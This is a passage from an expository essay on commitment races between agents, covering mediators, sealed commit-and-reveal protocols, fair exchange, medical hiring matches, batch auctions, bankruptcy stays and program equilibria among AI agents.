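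These results show which outcomes are possible, but not which one the agents will get. The payoffs add up to 100 in three of the four outcomes of the 70–30 game, so maximising the total does not help to choose among those three. The mediator that locks in against refusers leaves them with at most 30, so joint delegation is an equilibrium under any rule that gives each agent more than 30 on average. The mediator could toss a weighted coin that favours A seven times in eight, giving A an average of 65 and B 35, and B would still rather join than refuse. It could also make both agents clash 30% of the time and wait otherwise, which would give each an average of 35, and neither would have a reason to leave. Ashlagi and colleagues compare the power of mediators to that of repetition. In a repeated game, players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish one another later,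 and a suitable mediator could bring about any of these in a single encounter.

A mediator's recommendations can be self-enforcing without being fair. If a coin flip decides which agent is told to wait, that agent does best to wait even if the coin was weighted against it. McAleer and colleagues describe the choice among several correlated equilibria as an open question. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) adds that an agent may be able to influence the choice by not using the mediator, since the mediator may then compute a different equilibrium. The paper's solution works when there are many players and each has little effect on the others, which is nearly the opposite of two agents bargaining over a large stake.

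An equal split is the obvious rule for two agents in identical positions. Real agents will differ in what they need, what they contribute and how well they would do without a deal. To take these differences into account, a mediator has to learn about them, and if it relies on the agents' reports, they may have reason to lie. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, studied firms that compete on price and report private information to a mediator, which then recommends prices. When the private information is about the firms' own costs, no mediator can get reports that affect the outcome. When it is about demand for their products, a mediator can get such reports only if the lowest possible level of demand is far enough below the average. A public coin avoids this problem because it does not depend on reports, but somebody still has to set the odds.

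## Sealed commitments opened at the same time

The simplest way to stop agents from gaining by going first is to have each one lodge a sealed commitment with a mediator, which opens them all at an agreed time after every agent has committed. An agent gains nothing by lodging early, because the others choose without knowing what it has demanded. The mediator needs little power, since it doesn't act for the agents or have to decide what a fair division would be.

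### Commit and reveal

On paper, the mediator could simply hold envelopes. Computers can do much the same with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The calculation is easy, but with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that give the same string. If A wants to demand 70, a commit-and-reveal protocol runs like this:

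1. The agents and the mediator agree on a deadline, on what counts as a valid demand, and on what each demand obliges its author to do.
2. A picks a long random number, called a salt, and writes a text containing its name, its demand and the salt. It publishes the hash of this text and keeps the text secret. B does the same with its own demand.
3. At the deadline, the mediator stops accepting hashes.
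4. Both agents publish their texts, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that neither agent has changed its demand.

Without the salt, B could hash every whole-number demand from 0 to 100 and see which one matches A's hash. The name stops B from submitting A's hash as its own and later repeating A's text. An agent that wants to wait must also submit a hash of a text containing the word "wait". Otherwise, submitting a hash would reveal that an agent had committed to a demand.

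A hash fixes what A wrote but does not make A insist on 70 once the texts are public, so something else has to carry out the demands. For example, the mediator could hold the 100 and pay it out only as the opened commitments allow. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes how a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers run jointly, can replace the third party in an exchange.

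### When one side declines to open

The weak point is the last step, because somebody has to open first. Suppose both agents have sealed a demand for 70 and A publishes its text. B can now see that opening its own text will cause a clash. If the rules treat an unopened commitment as a decision to wait, B keeps its text secret and takes 30, and A gets 70 merely for having opened first. Agents that foresee this will both seal 70 and then hurry to open, so the race has only moved to a later stage. (The calculations with the 70–30 game are again only illustrations.)

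One solution is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it doesn't open its commitment. The deposit must be larger than 30, or B would still rather withhold its text than clash. It also matters who loses the money. In a scheme called NashX, both parties to a trade deposit more than the trade is worth, and any default may destroy all the deposits. *FileBounty* (2020) notes that this scheme does not resist extortion, since a party can threaten a default that would also hurt the other side.

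A mediator that can open the commitments itself doesn't need the agents' cooperation. *Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003) describes several ways to do this. A party can encrypt its item with a random key and deposit the key with a trustee, or encrypt the key so that only the trustee can read it. A dishonest party might send data that the trustee cannot decrypt, but in the second arrangement the party also signs what it sends, so the trustee can tell who is at fault. The mediator in the 70–30 game could then pay nothing to an agent whose commitment is unreadable.

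### Why two agents need a third party

Without a mediator, the agents would have to exchange binding signatures in turn, and the first to sign would give the other an option. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, give the example of a seller who signs a letter saying that the buyer will own a property, and owe the price, as soon as he signs too. The buyer can't get the property without promising to pay, but he can sign whenever he likes. Meanwhile, the seller can't sell to anyone else and doesn't know whether the property is still hers.

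Computer scientists call the underlying problem fair exchange. Two parties who distrust each other want to swap items so that either each gets the other's item or neither gets anything. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued in 1980 that no two-party protocol can guarantee this, and Michael Rabin reached the same conclusion independently. The parties must exchange messages in some order, so after some message one party has everything it needs while the other does not, and the first party can then stop. Sending the items in small pieces doesn't avoid the problem, although it can keep either side from getting far ahead. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie (1999), in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, point out that if the messages stop halfway, a party can't be sure whether the other is continuing or has left to sign with somebody else.

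Pagnia and Gärtner's *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999) proved the result for a different situation, where it holds even if everyone is honest. As Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain, the proof assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long and that a party may crash, so a party that hears nothing cannot tell whether its partner has crashed or is just slow. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a protocol for fair exchange would also solve distributed consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on a value. Other researchers had already proved that consensus is impossible under these conditions.

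Two agents can safely exchange hashes, because the recipient learns nothing useful from a hash alone. The problem arises when they reveal the texts, because an agent benefits from reading the other's text while it can still withhold its own. A mediator solves this by collecting both texts before releasing either. The agents must know which program the mediator is running, and the mediator must eventually answer every request. Pagnia and colleagues call these requirements trustworthiness and availability.

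A large enough group can do without an outsider. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that fair exchange is possible among many parties if fewer than a third of them cheat and every pair has a direct channel that delivers messages on time. Two agents cannot meet this condition if one of them might cheat.

### Calling on the third party only in a dispute

A third party that handles every exchange can become a bottleneck. Asokan, Schunter and Waidner therefore proposed optimistic protocols in 1997, in which the third party steps in only if someone cheats or crashes. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes the usual form. A first sends B its encrypted signature and a proof that the third party could decrypt it. B then sends its own signature, and A replies with its unencrypted signature. If B never answers, A can ask the third party to abort the exchange. If A takes B's signature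 and sends nothing back, B can ask the third party to decrypt A's signature, which it will do unless it has already aborted the exchange.

Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits. A long limit could leave one party waiting unacceptably long, and a short one exposed the other to being cheated. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) removed this dilemma by letting either party contact the third party at any time to force a fair end to the exchange.

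But a party that waits before involving the third party still gives the other party an advantage. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) proved that this happens in every protocol that is fair, optimistic and timely, meaning that neither party can be left waiting indefinitely. In the paper's example, a broker offers to sell shares at a fixed price and the buyer sends back his commitment. The buyer then waits for her reply, to avoid the cost and delay of involving the third party. Meanwhile, the broker looks for a customer who will sell her the shares for the same price or less. If she finds one, she completes the sale at a profit. If not, she tells the third party that the buyer never answered, and aborts.

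Sealed commitments are meant to remove this kind of advantage. Agents that bargain over large stakes should therefore send everything through the mediator, even if nobody is expected to cheat. Optimistic protocols reduce a mediator's workload most when there are many small exchanges, and a single large bargain adds little to that workload.

Chadha and colleagues think an optimistic protocol can at most prevent a party from proving to outsiders that it has the advantage. Garay and colleagues call such a protocol abuse-free. Without this protection, Alice could show an outsider that Bob is committed to a contract while she is not, and use this to get a better offer elsewhere. Garay and colleagues prevent this with a signature that convinces only its recipient. In simplified form, Alice proves that "either I signed this contract or I know Bob's private key". Bob knows he didn't make the proof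 himself, so it convinces him that Alice signed. It gives nobody else reason to believe this, because Bob could have made the same proof with his own key. If necessary, Alice or the third party can later convert the signature into one that anyone can check.

Such protocols are harder to design when there are more signers. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2004), in *Formal Analysis of Multi-Party Contract Signing*, examined Garay and MacKenzie's multi-party protocol and found serious fairness problems when there were four signers.

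### Sealed demands in the 70–30 game

Suppose the seal works perfectly and each agent must choose between locking in 70 and waiting. Neither can see the other's choice, so in the mixed equilibrium they still clash 16% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 42. Nearly half of all encounters still end 70–30, but speed no longer decides which agent gets the 70, so a fast agent can't exploit a slow one.

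Sealing commitments is not always an improvement. If A is reliably faster in an open race and B always learns of A's commitment in time, A gets 70, B gets 30 and they never clash. Sealing raises B's expected share from 30 to 42 but lowers A's from 70 to 42, and the total falls from 100 to 84. If the agents are equally fast, each expects 50 from an open race in which the second to commit always learns of the first's commitment in time. Sealing then leaves both better off only if the open race would end in a clash more than 16% of the time, or if hurrying harms them in some other way.

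Agents who hurry may well do worse because they commit knowing less, whereas a common deadline lets them think until it arrives. The extra time is more useful if they can choose among many demands. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and both seal a demand for 50. Neither gains by asking for 60, because the demands would then exceed 100. Sealing therefore makes an equal split stable, which it is not in an open race, where the first agent would demand 70 and the second would accept 30.

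Opening sealed commitments at the same time does not single out the equal split. Demands of 70 and 30 are just as stable as 50 and 50, and so is any other pair that adds up to 100. Two agents that disagree slightly about what is fair might seal demands of 55 and 50 and get nothing, unless a further rule settles demands that total more than 100.

Committing first gives an agent an advantage only if the other side learns of the commitment in time. Opening sealed commitments simultaneously is meant to prevent only that. The commitments are still irrevocable, so incompatible ones still clash, and an agent that learns or guesses what the other has sealed still does best to adjust to it.

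### Leaks and early proofs

The mediator may itself leak the commitments. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, draw on experience with blockchains, where whoever orders users' transactions can read them first and insert its own just before or after. They also warn that agents may bribe a mediator, or jam the network so that other agents' commitments never reach the mediator. Hashes protect against some of this, because the mediator cannot read the demands before the deadline. But if the mediator holds keys to open the commitment of an agent that refuses to do so, it can also use them early. Dividing each key among several trustees, so that none can use it alone, would reduce this risk.

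Commitments would be even easier to manipulate if they counted in order of arrival. *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* shows that a network of computers cannot achieve one natural notion of fair ordering when it has to agree on the order of messages. With a common deadline, the order of arrival doesn't matter, though the mediator must still decide whether each hash arrived in time.

Even a small chance of a leak brings back part of the reward for committing first. With a perfect seal, an agent in the mixed equilibrium expects a payoff of 42 whether it locks in or waits. If there is a 10% chance that B learns of A's lock-in before sealing its own choice, and B otherwise behaves as before, A expects 44.8 from locking in and still 42 from waiting.

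An agent that has locked in therefore wants the other agent to know about its commitment, and the protocol lets it prove that commitment early. A publishes its hash and then privately sends B the text. B hashes the text, and the match proves that A is bound to 70. If B has not yet sealed its own choice, it waits, and A gets 70. B can protect itself by ignoring messages until it has sealed, or by sealing early, but if both agents seal early, they are racing again.

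The mediator could make early proofs useless by taking commitments over a private channel and letting agents replace them until the deadline, because the text that A shows B might not be A's final one. But the commitments would then bind only at the deadline, and an agent that can visibly give up its ability to send a replacement could still bind itself earlier.

Signatures that convince only the mediator are another possible defence, with a similar weakness. Garay and colleagues describe an attack in which a signer splits its secret key with an outsider from the start, so that neither can sign alone. The outsider knows what the signer has signed because it took part in the signing. Garay and colleagues believe the only technical defence is to make each signer prove in isolation that it knows its own key before anyone accepts that key as valid. An AI agent that lets others inspect its code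 or memory might not need to split its key to prove what it has sealed.

### Agents that predict each other

Sealing a message does not hide the reasoning that produced it. If B can work out A's demand from A's program, as the January agent did from the plans for the June agent, the mediator's deadline makes no difference.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that agents can avoid commitment races by refusing to simulate each other until they have made their own commitments. Each agent can take its time, the post claims, because it only needs to commit before it simulates the others. In effect, each agent would seal its own commitment without a mediator.

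On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent has reason to add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any opponent that bound itself without foreseeing the exception. The exception seems to have no downside, since it cannot have encouraged an opponent that didn't foresee it. But if agents add it, those that blindly bind themselves to extreme demands will win after all.

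A commenter argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent that made the decision has since made itself unable to negotiate. The author thought this might be right. But the punishment works only if the expected refusal somehow influenced that decision, and the author was unsure whether a much simpler agent could anticipate a more complex one well enough for that.

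Even moderately accurate prediction can matter. Suppose B correctly predicts A's sealed choice with probability a, whatever A chooses, and picks the best reply to its prediction. A then expects 70a from locking in and 50 − 20a from waiting, so it should lock in if a is above 5/9, or about 56%. If B is right 90% of the time, A expects 63 from locking in and B expects 27. Being good at predicting hurts B, just as seeing A's commitment in the open would. If each agent believes that the other can predict it this well, both will lock in, and they will clash if either is wrong about this.

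An agent can make its choice unpredictable by leaving it to a physical random process. If both agents do this and lock in with probability 0.4, they return to the mixed equilibrium. But an agent that expects the other to predict its choice and give way would do worse by randomising.

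## Human institutions that replaced early offers with a common deadline

New doctors in the United States get their first hospital jobs through sealed lists and a common deadline. Students and hospitals rank each other, and a computer matches them all at once. The profession adopted this system in 1952, after decades of hospitals trying to hire just ahead of one another. Securities traders and creditors face similar races. The remedies in these fields remove different parts of the first mover's advantage, and each relies on something that AI agents may not have.

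### Hiring doctors two years before they graduate

By 1944, American hospitals were hiring medical students two years before graduation. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes several dozen markets in which hiring dates gradually moved earlier, a process economists call unravelling. Early hiring hurts both sides because employers know less about the applicants, and applicants know less about what they want. But an employer that waits on its own may lose the best candidates to its rivals.

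Employers who hire early often make exploding offers, which an applicant must accept or refuse almost at once. Suppose an applicant values such an offer at 50 and hopes for a job worth 80, but will get nothing if he refuses and the better job doesn't come. He should refuse only if he thinks his chance of getting the better job is above 5/8. As more employers hire early, fewer jobs remain for those who wait, which lowers the chance of getting a better job and leads more applicants to accept early offers. The employer is in much the same position as the first speaker in Schelling's "cross my heart" society.

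In 1945, medical schools tried to impose a common hiring date by refusing to release information about students before it. Hiring returned to the final year of medical school, but the race continued over how long offers stayed open. Students held on to offers while they hoped for better ones, and by the time a hospital received a late refusal, its next choices had often accepted positions elsewhere. Hospitals had to leave offers open for ten days in 1945, but by 1949 even 12 hours seemed too long.

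Federal judges had a similar experience when they tried to stop hiring law clerks more than a year in advance. Many of them agreed to make no offers before noon on 1 May 1990. According to Judge Patricia Wald, some of her colleagues phoned early, and almost all the hiring in her court was over by 12:15. When she and others surveyed the appeals judges, 52 of the 65 who replied said some applicants they wanted to interview had taken a job before the deadline.

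Some judges opposed a common date. Alex Kozinski, then a fairly new judge on the west coast, argued that it would take away "a very important bargaining tool". If everyone hired at once, judges in prestigious courts near the best law schools would attract the strongest applicants. A less favoured judge could compete by making an early offer and sparing the applicant months of anxiety. His objection also applies to commitment races, since an agent that is weaker in other respects may rely on its speed.

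Unravelling still happens. Albert, writing for a pathologists' magazine, reports that American pathology fellowship programmes have been recruiting ever earlier and pressing applicants for quick answers. More than one attempt to standardise the dates failed. Since 2023, a growing number of subspecialties have turned to a centralised match instead.

### A clearinghouse that makes waiting safe

A match of this kind is a clearinghouse, a central body that collects everyone's rankings and decides who works where. Niederle and Roth (2007), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring*, describe the procedure the computer follows when applicants do the proposing:

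1. Each applicant applies to the employer at the top of his list.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next employer on their lists. Employers compare them with the applicants they are already holding, and again keep only the ones they rank highest.
4. When a round produces no new rejections, the provisional places become final.

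The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. If an applicant prefers some other hospital to his own, he must already have applied there, and that hospital must have filled its places with people it preferred. In simple versions of the procedure, an applicant also can't gain by misstating his preferences. If he lists a very desirable hospital first and it turns him down, his chances at the others are no worse.

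The first mover's advantage depends on the other side adjusting to the early move, and the clearinghouse removes the pressure to adjust. If enough others also wait, an applicant can refuse an exploding offer and still be considered by every employer on his list, and an employer can wait without losing applicants who would have preferred to work there.

British experience suggests that the details of the procedure matter. In the 1960s, each region of the National Health Service designed its own clearinghouse. Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the rank that a student gave a hospital by the rank that the hospital gave the student, and filled the places with the lowest products first. Suppose a hospital and student A rank each other fourth, for a product of 16. If student B ranks the hospital first and the hospital ranks B fifteenth, their product is 15, so B gets the place. The hospital and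 A would have done better to agree privately beforehand, and many hospitals and students did so. By the time Newcastle gave up its scheme in 1981, 80% of the lists from both sides named a single choice, arranged in advance. Edinburgh and Cardiff adopted stable procedures, which halted the unravelling.

These regions differed in other ways, so Kagel and Roth compared the two procedures in a laboratory in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000). Six participants played firms and six played workers. Matching with someone from the more productive half of the other side was worth about $15, matching with anyone else was worth about $5, and matching early cost each partner $1 or $2. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, Kagel and Roth introduced either the Newcastle procedure or a stable one. By the last five rounds, early matches cost the group $6.14 a round under the Newcastle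 procedure and $1.74 under the stable one.

The experiment had only three sessions for each procedure, and in further sessions where participants lost less from a poor match, the two procedures performed much more alike. When the clearinghouse opened, the more productive firms and workers kept matching early almost as much as before. Some failed to find an early partner and so ended up in the clearinghouse, where they had a good experience if it was the stable one. Workers learned to refuse early offers before firms learned to stop making them.

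Roth and Xing note that the medical schools at Cambridge and the London Hospital successfully used unstable matching procedures. Each market had only about 100 positions, and participants dealt with one another repeatedly, which may have discouraged private deals.

A clearinghouse is less useful for dividing a fixed amount. The main American match fills about 20,000 places a year, and Niederle and Roth report that the choice of which side proposes affects about one applicant in a thousand. Once hospitals and students agreed that the result should be stable, they therefore had little to fight over in designing the procedure. Two agents who must share 100 have no other partners, so a clearinghouse could set when they bargain but would not settle their shares.

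### The match that collapsed and came back

Gastroenterologists, who treat diseases of the digestive system, began hiring trainees through a match in 1986. It worked well for about ten years. Then the specialty's leaders endorsed cutting the number of trainees by 25% to 50% over five years, and the training became a year longer. Many more young doctors than expected did not apply. In 1996, there were fewer applicants than positions for the first time, and the match filled only 75% of its positions. Programme directors left with vacancies began to hire before the match. They withdrew 16% of the advertised positions in 1997, 44% in 1998 and 60% in 1999, when only 14 positions were left. The match was formally abandoned in 2000.

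A shortage of applicants doesn't explain the collapse by itself, since the match for infectious disease specialists has survived persistent shortages. McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004), in *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, suspected that the match collapsed because directors knew about the shortage and applicants didn't. Directors could see how few applications they had received. Applicants knew that positions had been cut, but not how far the number of applicants had fallen, so they may have accepted early offers that they could safely have refused.

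They tested this in a laboratory market with a stable clearinghouse. After 30 rounds, they removed two of the four most sought-after workers, leaving two such workers for three equally sought-after firms. Firms made many more early offers whether or not workers knew about the change. When workers knew, they accepted 32% of the offers made one period early, and participation in the match fell by 9.3%. When only firms knew, workers accepted 55% of those offers, and participation fell by 30%. In both versions, about 80% of participants were again waiting for the match by the last five rounds. The experiment shows that a change that only firms know about can be enough to set off a collapse, though it can't prove that this is what happened in 1996.

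Early hiring needs an employer willing to offer and an applicant willing to accept. *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply* (Niederle, Roth and Ünver, 2010) presents a model in which hiring can happen inefficiently early in equilibrium only when the numbers on the two sides are comparable. This suggests that a mediator should protect the agents who receive early commitments, because committing early gains less when those agents know they can safely refuse.

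After the match ended, hiring moved earlier from year to year. In a 2005 survey that about 40% of programmes answered, 21% said that no candidate had taken longer than an hour to respond to an offer. The share of trainees who moved to a different hospital for their specialist training had risen by about eight percentage points under the match, and fell by about seven after it ended.

Of the 60 directors who answered the question, 50 said bringing back the match would be better than the existing system if most programmes took part, but they did not trust one another to wait. Deborah Proctor, the gastroenterologist who led the effort to restart it, was getting several emails a day from directors, which she summed up as "I want to make sure MY competition is in the match". Some less prestigious programmes preferred not to have a match, because early hiring let them keep talented doctors from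 their own hospitals who might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Opposition also came from outside the specialty. In 2002, three former trainees sued the organisers of the medical matches, alleging that they had conspired to hold down pay. Niederle and Roth compared salaries across medical specialties and found no significant difference between those with a match and those without. In 2004, Congress passed a law confirming that antitrust rules do not forbid such matches, and the court dismissed the case.

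To overcome the distrust, the four professional societies for gastroenterology adopted a rule that let applicants resign from positions they had accepted early and enter the match. They modeled the rule on an agreement among American graduate schools that lets students withdraw from any acceptance until 15 April. Because early acceptances are no longer binding under such a rule, a director who presses an applicant into accepting may lose that applicant later, when other good applicants are no longer available. An experiment reported in *Market Culture* found inefficiently early hiring when offers could explode and acceptances were binding. Making acceptances non-binding or banning exploding offers helped prevent it.

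Niederle and Roth, who helped design the rule, had suggested a stronger version, in which an applicant could keep his early job while he tried for a better one in the match. In the illustration above, he would have 50 for certain and a chance of 80. Under the version the societies adopted, he must resign first. If the early employer won't take him back, he again needs a better than 5/8 chance of the job worth 80 for resigning to be worthwhile. The rule still made early offers less attractive to employers, and the match returned in June 2006 with 121 of the 154 eligible programmes. It filled 98% of the positions offered, and by its second year interviews were taking place about as late as in comparable specialties.

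Gastroenterologists had professional societies that could speak for nearly all the employers and change how binding an acceptance was. They also hired every year, so a director who made early offers would have to face the same colleagues again. The match agreement is now legally binding, according to the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA). AI agents built by rival companies or governments may share no such body, and a right to back out of an early commitment would not help an agent that has deleted its own ability to change course.

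### Speed races on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share for 100 when public news raises its value to 101. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while nine other traders, each as fast as the dealer, rush to accept it. The dealer will be first only one time in ten and otherwise loses 1, even though everyone learned the news at the same moment. These numbers are again an illustration. To cover such losses, dealers have to offer worse prices to everybody.

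Because the earliest order always stands, traders never clash, but the same rule makes being first more valuable, as it would in the 70–30 game. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), a draft of a paper published two years later, showed that prices which normally move together stop doing so over very short intervals, giving the fastest trader a nearly riskless profit. As traders spent heavily on faster connections, the median gap for one pair of investments that track the same American share index fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed.

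They propose a frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval and then processes them together at a single price. The draft suggested an interval of one second, and the final version, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), gives a tenth of a second as an example. If the news arrives early in the interval, the dealer has time to cancel. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster gains from it only if the news comes in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, which is one ten-thousandth of a tenth-of-a-second interval. Even then, if several fast traders want the same share, they have to compete on price instead of speed.

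A batch auction, like a mediator for sealed commitments, removes the second premise of the first mover's advantage, which is that the early move reaches the other side in time to affect the outcome. A faster cable would therefore give a trader little advantage.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races using messages from the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out. For the largest companies, there was about one race per minute in each share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about a fifth of all trading. A typical race was worth very little, but the researchers estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

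Exchanges have had little reason to end races for trading speed. According to a summary of a talk by Budish published by a16z crypto, an investment firm, exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. Traders pay for faster data and for space to put their computers next to the exchange's own. In a model that Budish developed with Robin Lee and John Shim, an exchange that introduced batch auctions could attract business from its rivals. But if the rivals copied it, no exchange could charge much for speed, so an established exchange may prefer not to switch. The Taiwan Stock Exchange moved in the opposite direction in 2020, replacing its periodic auctions with continuous trading.

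A mediator for AI agents could face the same temptation if it can charge for early access or faster connections. Anyone who wants to trade on an exchange must send orders to its computers and accept its clock, and regulators can order the exchange to change its rules. AI agents, by contrast, can make commitments anywhere, so an agent that dislikes waiting for the auction could announce its commitment elsewhere.

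### Taking back what the first creditor grabbed

When a company cannot pay its debts, each lender has reason to seize what it can before the others do. Suppose a company owes 100 to each of two lenders and is worth 120 if it stays in business, but only 80 if it is broken up. If both lenders wait, they get 60 each. If one seizes the assets first, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. If both try at once, the company is broken up and they get 40 each. Seizing is better whatever the other lender does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the 70–30 game. (The example is an illustration, and ignores legal costs.)

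Bankruptcy law replaces a race among creditors with a collective procedure. The legal scholar Thomas Jackson argued in 1982 that creditors would agree to such a procedure if they could all negotiate beforehand. In the United States, filing for bankruptcy triggers an automatic stay, which immediately forbids most creditors to sue, collect debts or seize property, without a judge having to order it. A creditor that violates the stay can be made to return what it took and may be punished. Creditors that have fallen behind in the race can start the procedure themselves under certain conditions.

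The stay alone would only make creditors hurry to collect before the filing. American law therefore lets the bankruptcy trustee recover many payments that the debtor made while insolvent in the 90 days before the filing, if they left the creditor better off than a liquidation would have. For insiders, such as directors and relatives, the period is a year, since they are likely to see trouble coming sooner. The trustee does not have to prove that the creditor meant to get ahead of the others, though under English law it matters whether the debtor wanted to favour the creditor.

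Recovery allows the early move to be undone. If the first lender in the example must return the 80 and share it equally, it ends up with 40, compared with 60 if both had waited, so seizing the assets no longer pays if the other lender waits. If recovery succeeds only with probability s, seizing brings 80 − 40s on average, so s must be above one half to deter it. Even certain recovery is a weak deterrent when the company will be broken up anyway. A lender that waits will then get 40, and one that seizes the assets will get at least 40, because the usual penalty is just to give the money back. The law also gives creditors a reason to act even earlier, because a lender that foresees the failure and collects 91 days before the filing can usually keep the money.

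Creditors have pressed for exceptions to these rules. Suppliers can often keep payments made in the ordinary course of business, and Congress made this defence easier to use in 2005. Banks with collateral can ask the court to lift the stay if the collateral is losing value. Dealers in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, won the right to close out their contracts despite the stay. They argued that a delay could spread losses from one firm to another. Many used this right when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Regulators have since pressed the largest dealers to accept a short delay when a major bank fails.

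A bankruptcy court can change the result of a race among creditors after it has started, because the law allowing the court to undo earlier seizures was already in force. A mediator that held the 100 in the 70–30 game could do something similar by refusing to pay more than 50 on any demand locked in before bargaining opened. The court can do this because it has power over the debtor's property and over creditors within its reach, but it may be unable to recover assets that a foreign creditor has seized abroad. If two AI agents contested a resource that neither a court nor a mediator controlled, nobody could take back what the first one grabbed.

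## Commitments that depend on each other

Even where no court or mediator can take back an early grab, agents may be able to deter one by tying their commitments together. A conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what others have committed to. In the 70–30 game, A might bind itself to the rule "I wait if you wait, otherwise I lock in 70". A sealed demand can't do this, because it stays the same whatever the other agent has sealed. (The calculations with the 70–30 game are again illustrations.)

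If B learns of A's rule before choosing, B gets 50 by waiting and nothing by locking in, so it waits. A first mover gets 70 only if the other side adjusts to its demand, and A has bound itself not to adjust.

The rule helps A only through its effect on B. If B is going to wait anyway, A gets 50 under the rule when it could have got 70 by locking in. If B has already locked in, A loses the 30 it could have had by waiting. A harsher rule is "I wait if you have adopted this same rule, otherwise I lock in 70". It gives A 70 when B waits without adopting the rule, so B has a reason to adopt it too. The threat and the payoffs are then the same as with the punishing mediator, but each agent adopts a rule instead of giving someone else the right to act for it.

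### Promises that go round in circles

Suppose both agents adopt the first rule, so that each waits if the other waits and otherwise locks in. Both waiting and both locking in are consistent with the rules, which don't determine which will happen. Other pairs of rules have no consistent outcome. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do the opposite of A, they cannot both keep their promises.

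Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. In 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard had tried to avoid such contradictions with an infinite hierarchy of rules, in which a rule at one level responds to the other player's rule at the level below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this scheme found few applications because of its complexity.

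Their own solution is to let a commitment depend on the other side's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. If each shop promises to undercut the price *printed* in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450 without contradiction. Each shop can work out its response to any advertisement the other might print, so every pair of advertisements leads to exactly one pair of prices.

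### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs suit this solution because a program is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program can read the other before choosing. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

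A version for the 70–30 game would wait if the two programs' texts match and lock in 70 if they don't. If both agents submit it, they get 50 each. If B changes even one character of its program, A's program locks in 70 and B gets at most 30. Neither agent gains by submitting a different program while the other keeps this one, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Comparing the texts avoids circularity because neither program has to work out what the other will do.

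Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. The shared program contains an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. It compares the other players' programs with its own text, one after another, and carries out the relevant punishment if one differs. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs can be viewed as a mediator. But the computer doesn't need its own rule about what the players should do, and it doesn't have to carry out their actions.

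This scheme fails unless the programs' texts match exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Suppose two agents want an equal split, and each writes a program that offers one to any like-minded partner. If they worded the programs differently, each program would treat the other as uncooperative, and the agents would clash. The agents therefore have to agree on a text beforehand, which may be no easier than agreeing on a division.

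Researchers have looked for programs that respond to what another program does instead of how it is written. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes one kind, which cooperates if it can find a proof that the opponent's program will cooperate with it. Another kind runs the opponent's program to see what it does. This brings back the circularity, because A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on without end.

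*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) starts from Tennenholtz's exact-copy program and develops more robust ones. To end the chain of simulations, each program can wait without running a simulation 1% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually waits without simulating further, and every program above it copies that choice, so both wait. An opponent that always locks in gets 70 only in the 1% of cases where the program doesn't simulate it, or 0.7 on average.

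Language models can read programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers disguised the strategies' names, and about 84% when they scrambled almost every name in the code. Errors of that size are tolerable in the 70–30 game. If A's program has a 12% chance of misclassifying a determined aggressor as an agent that will wait, the aggressor's expected payoff is still only 8.4.

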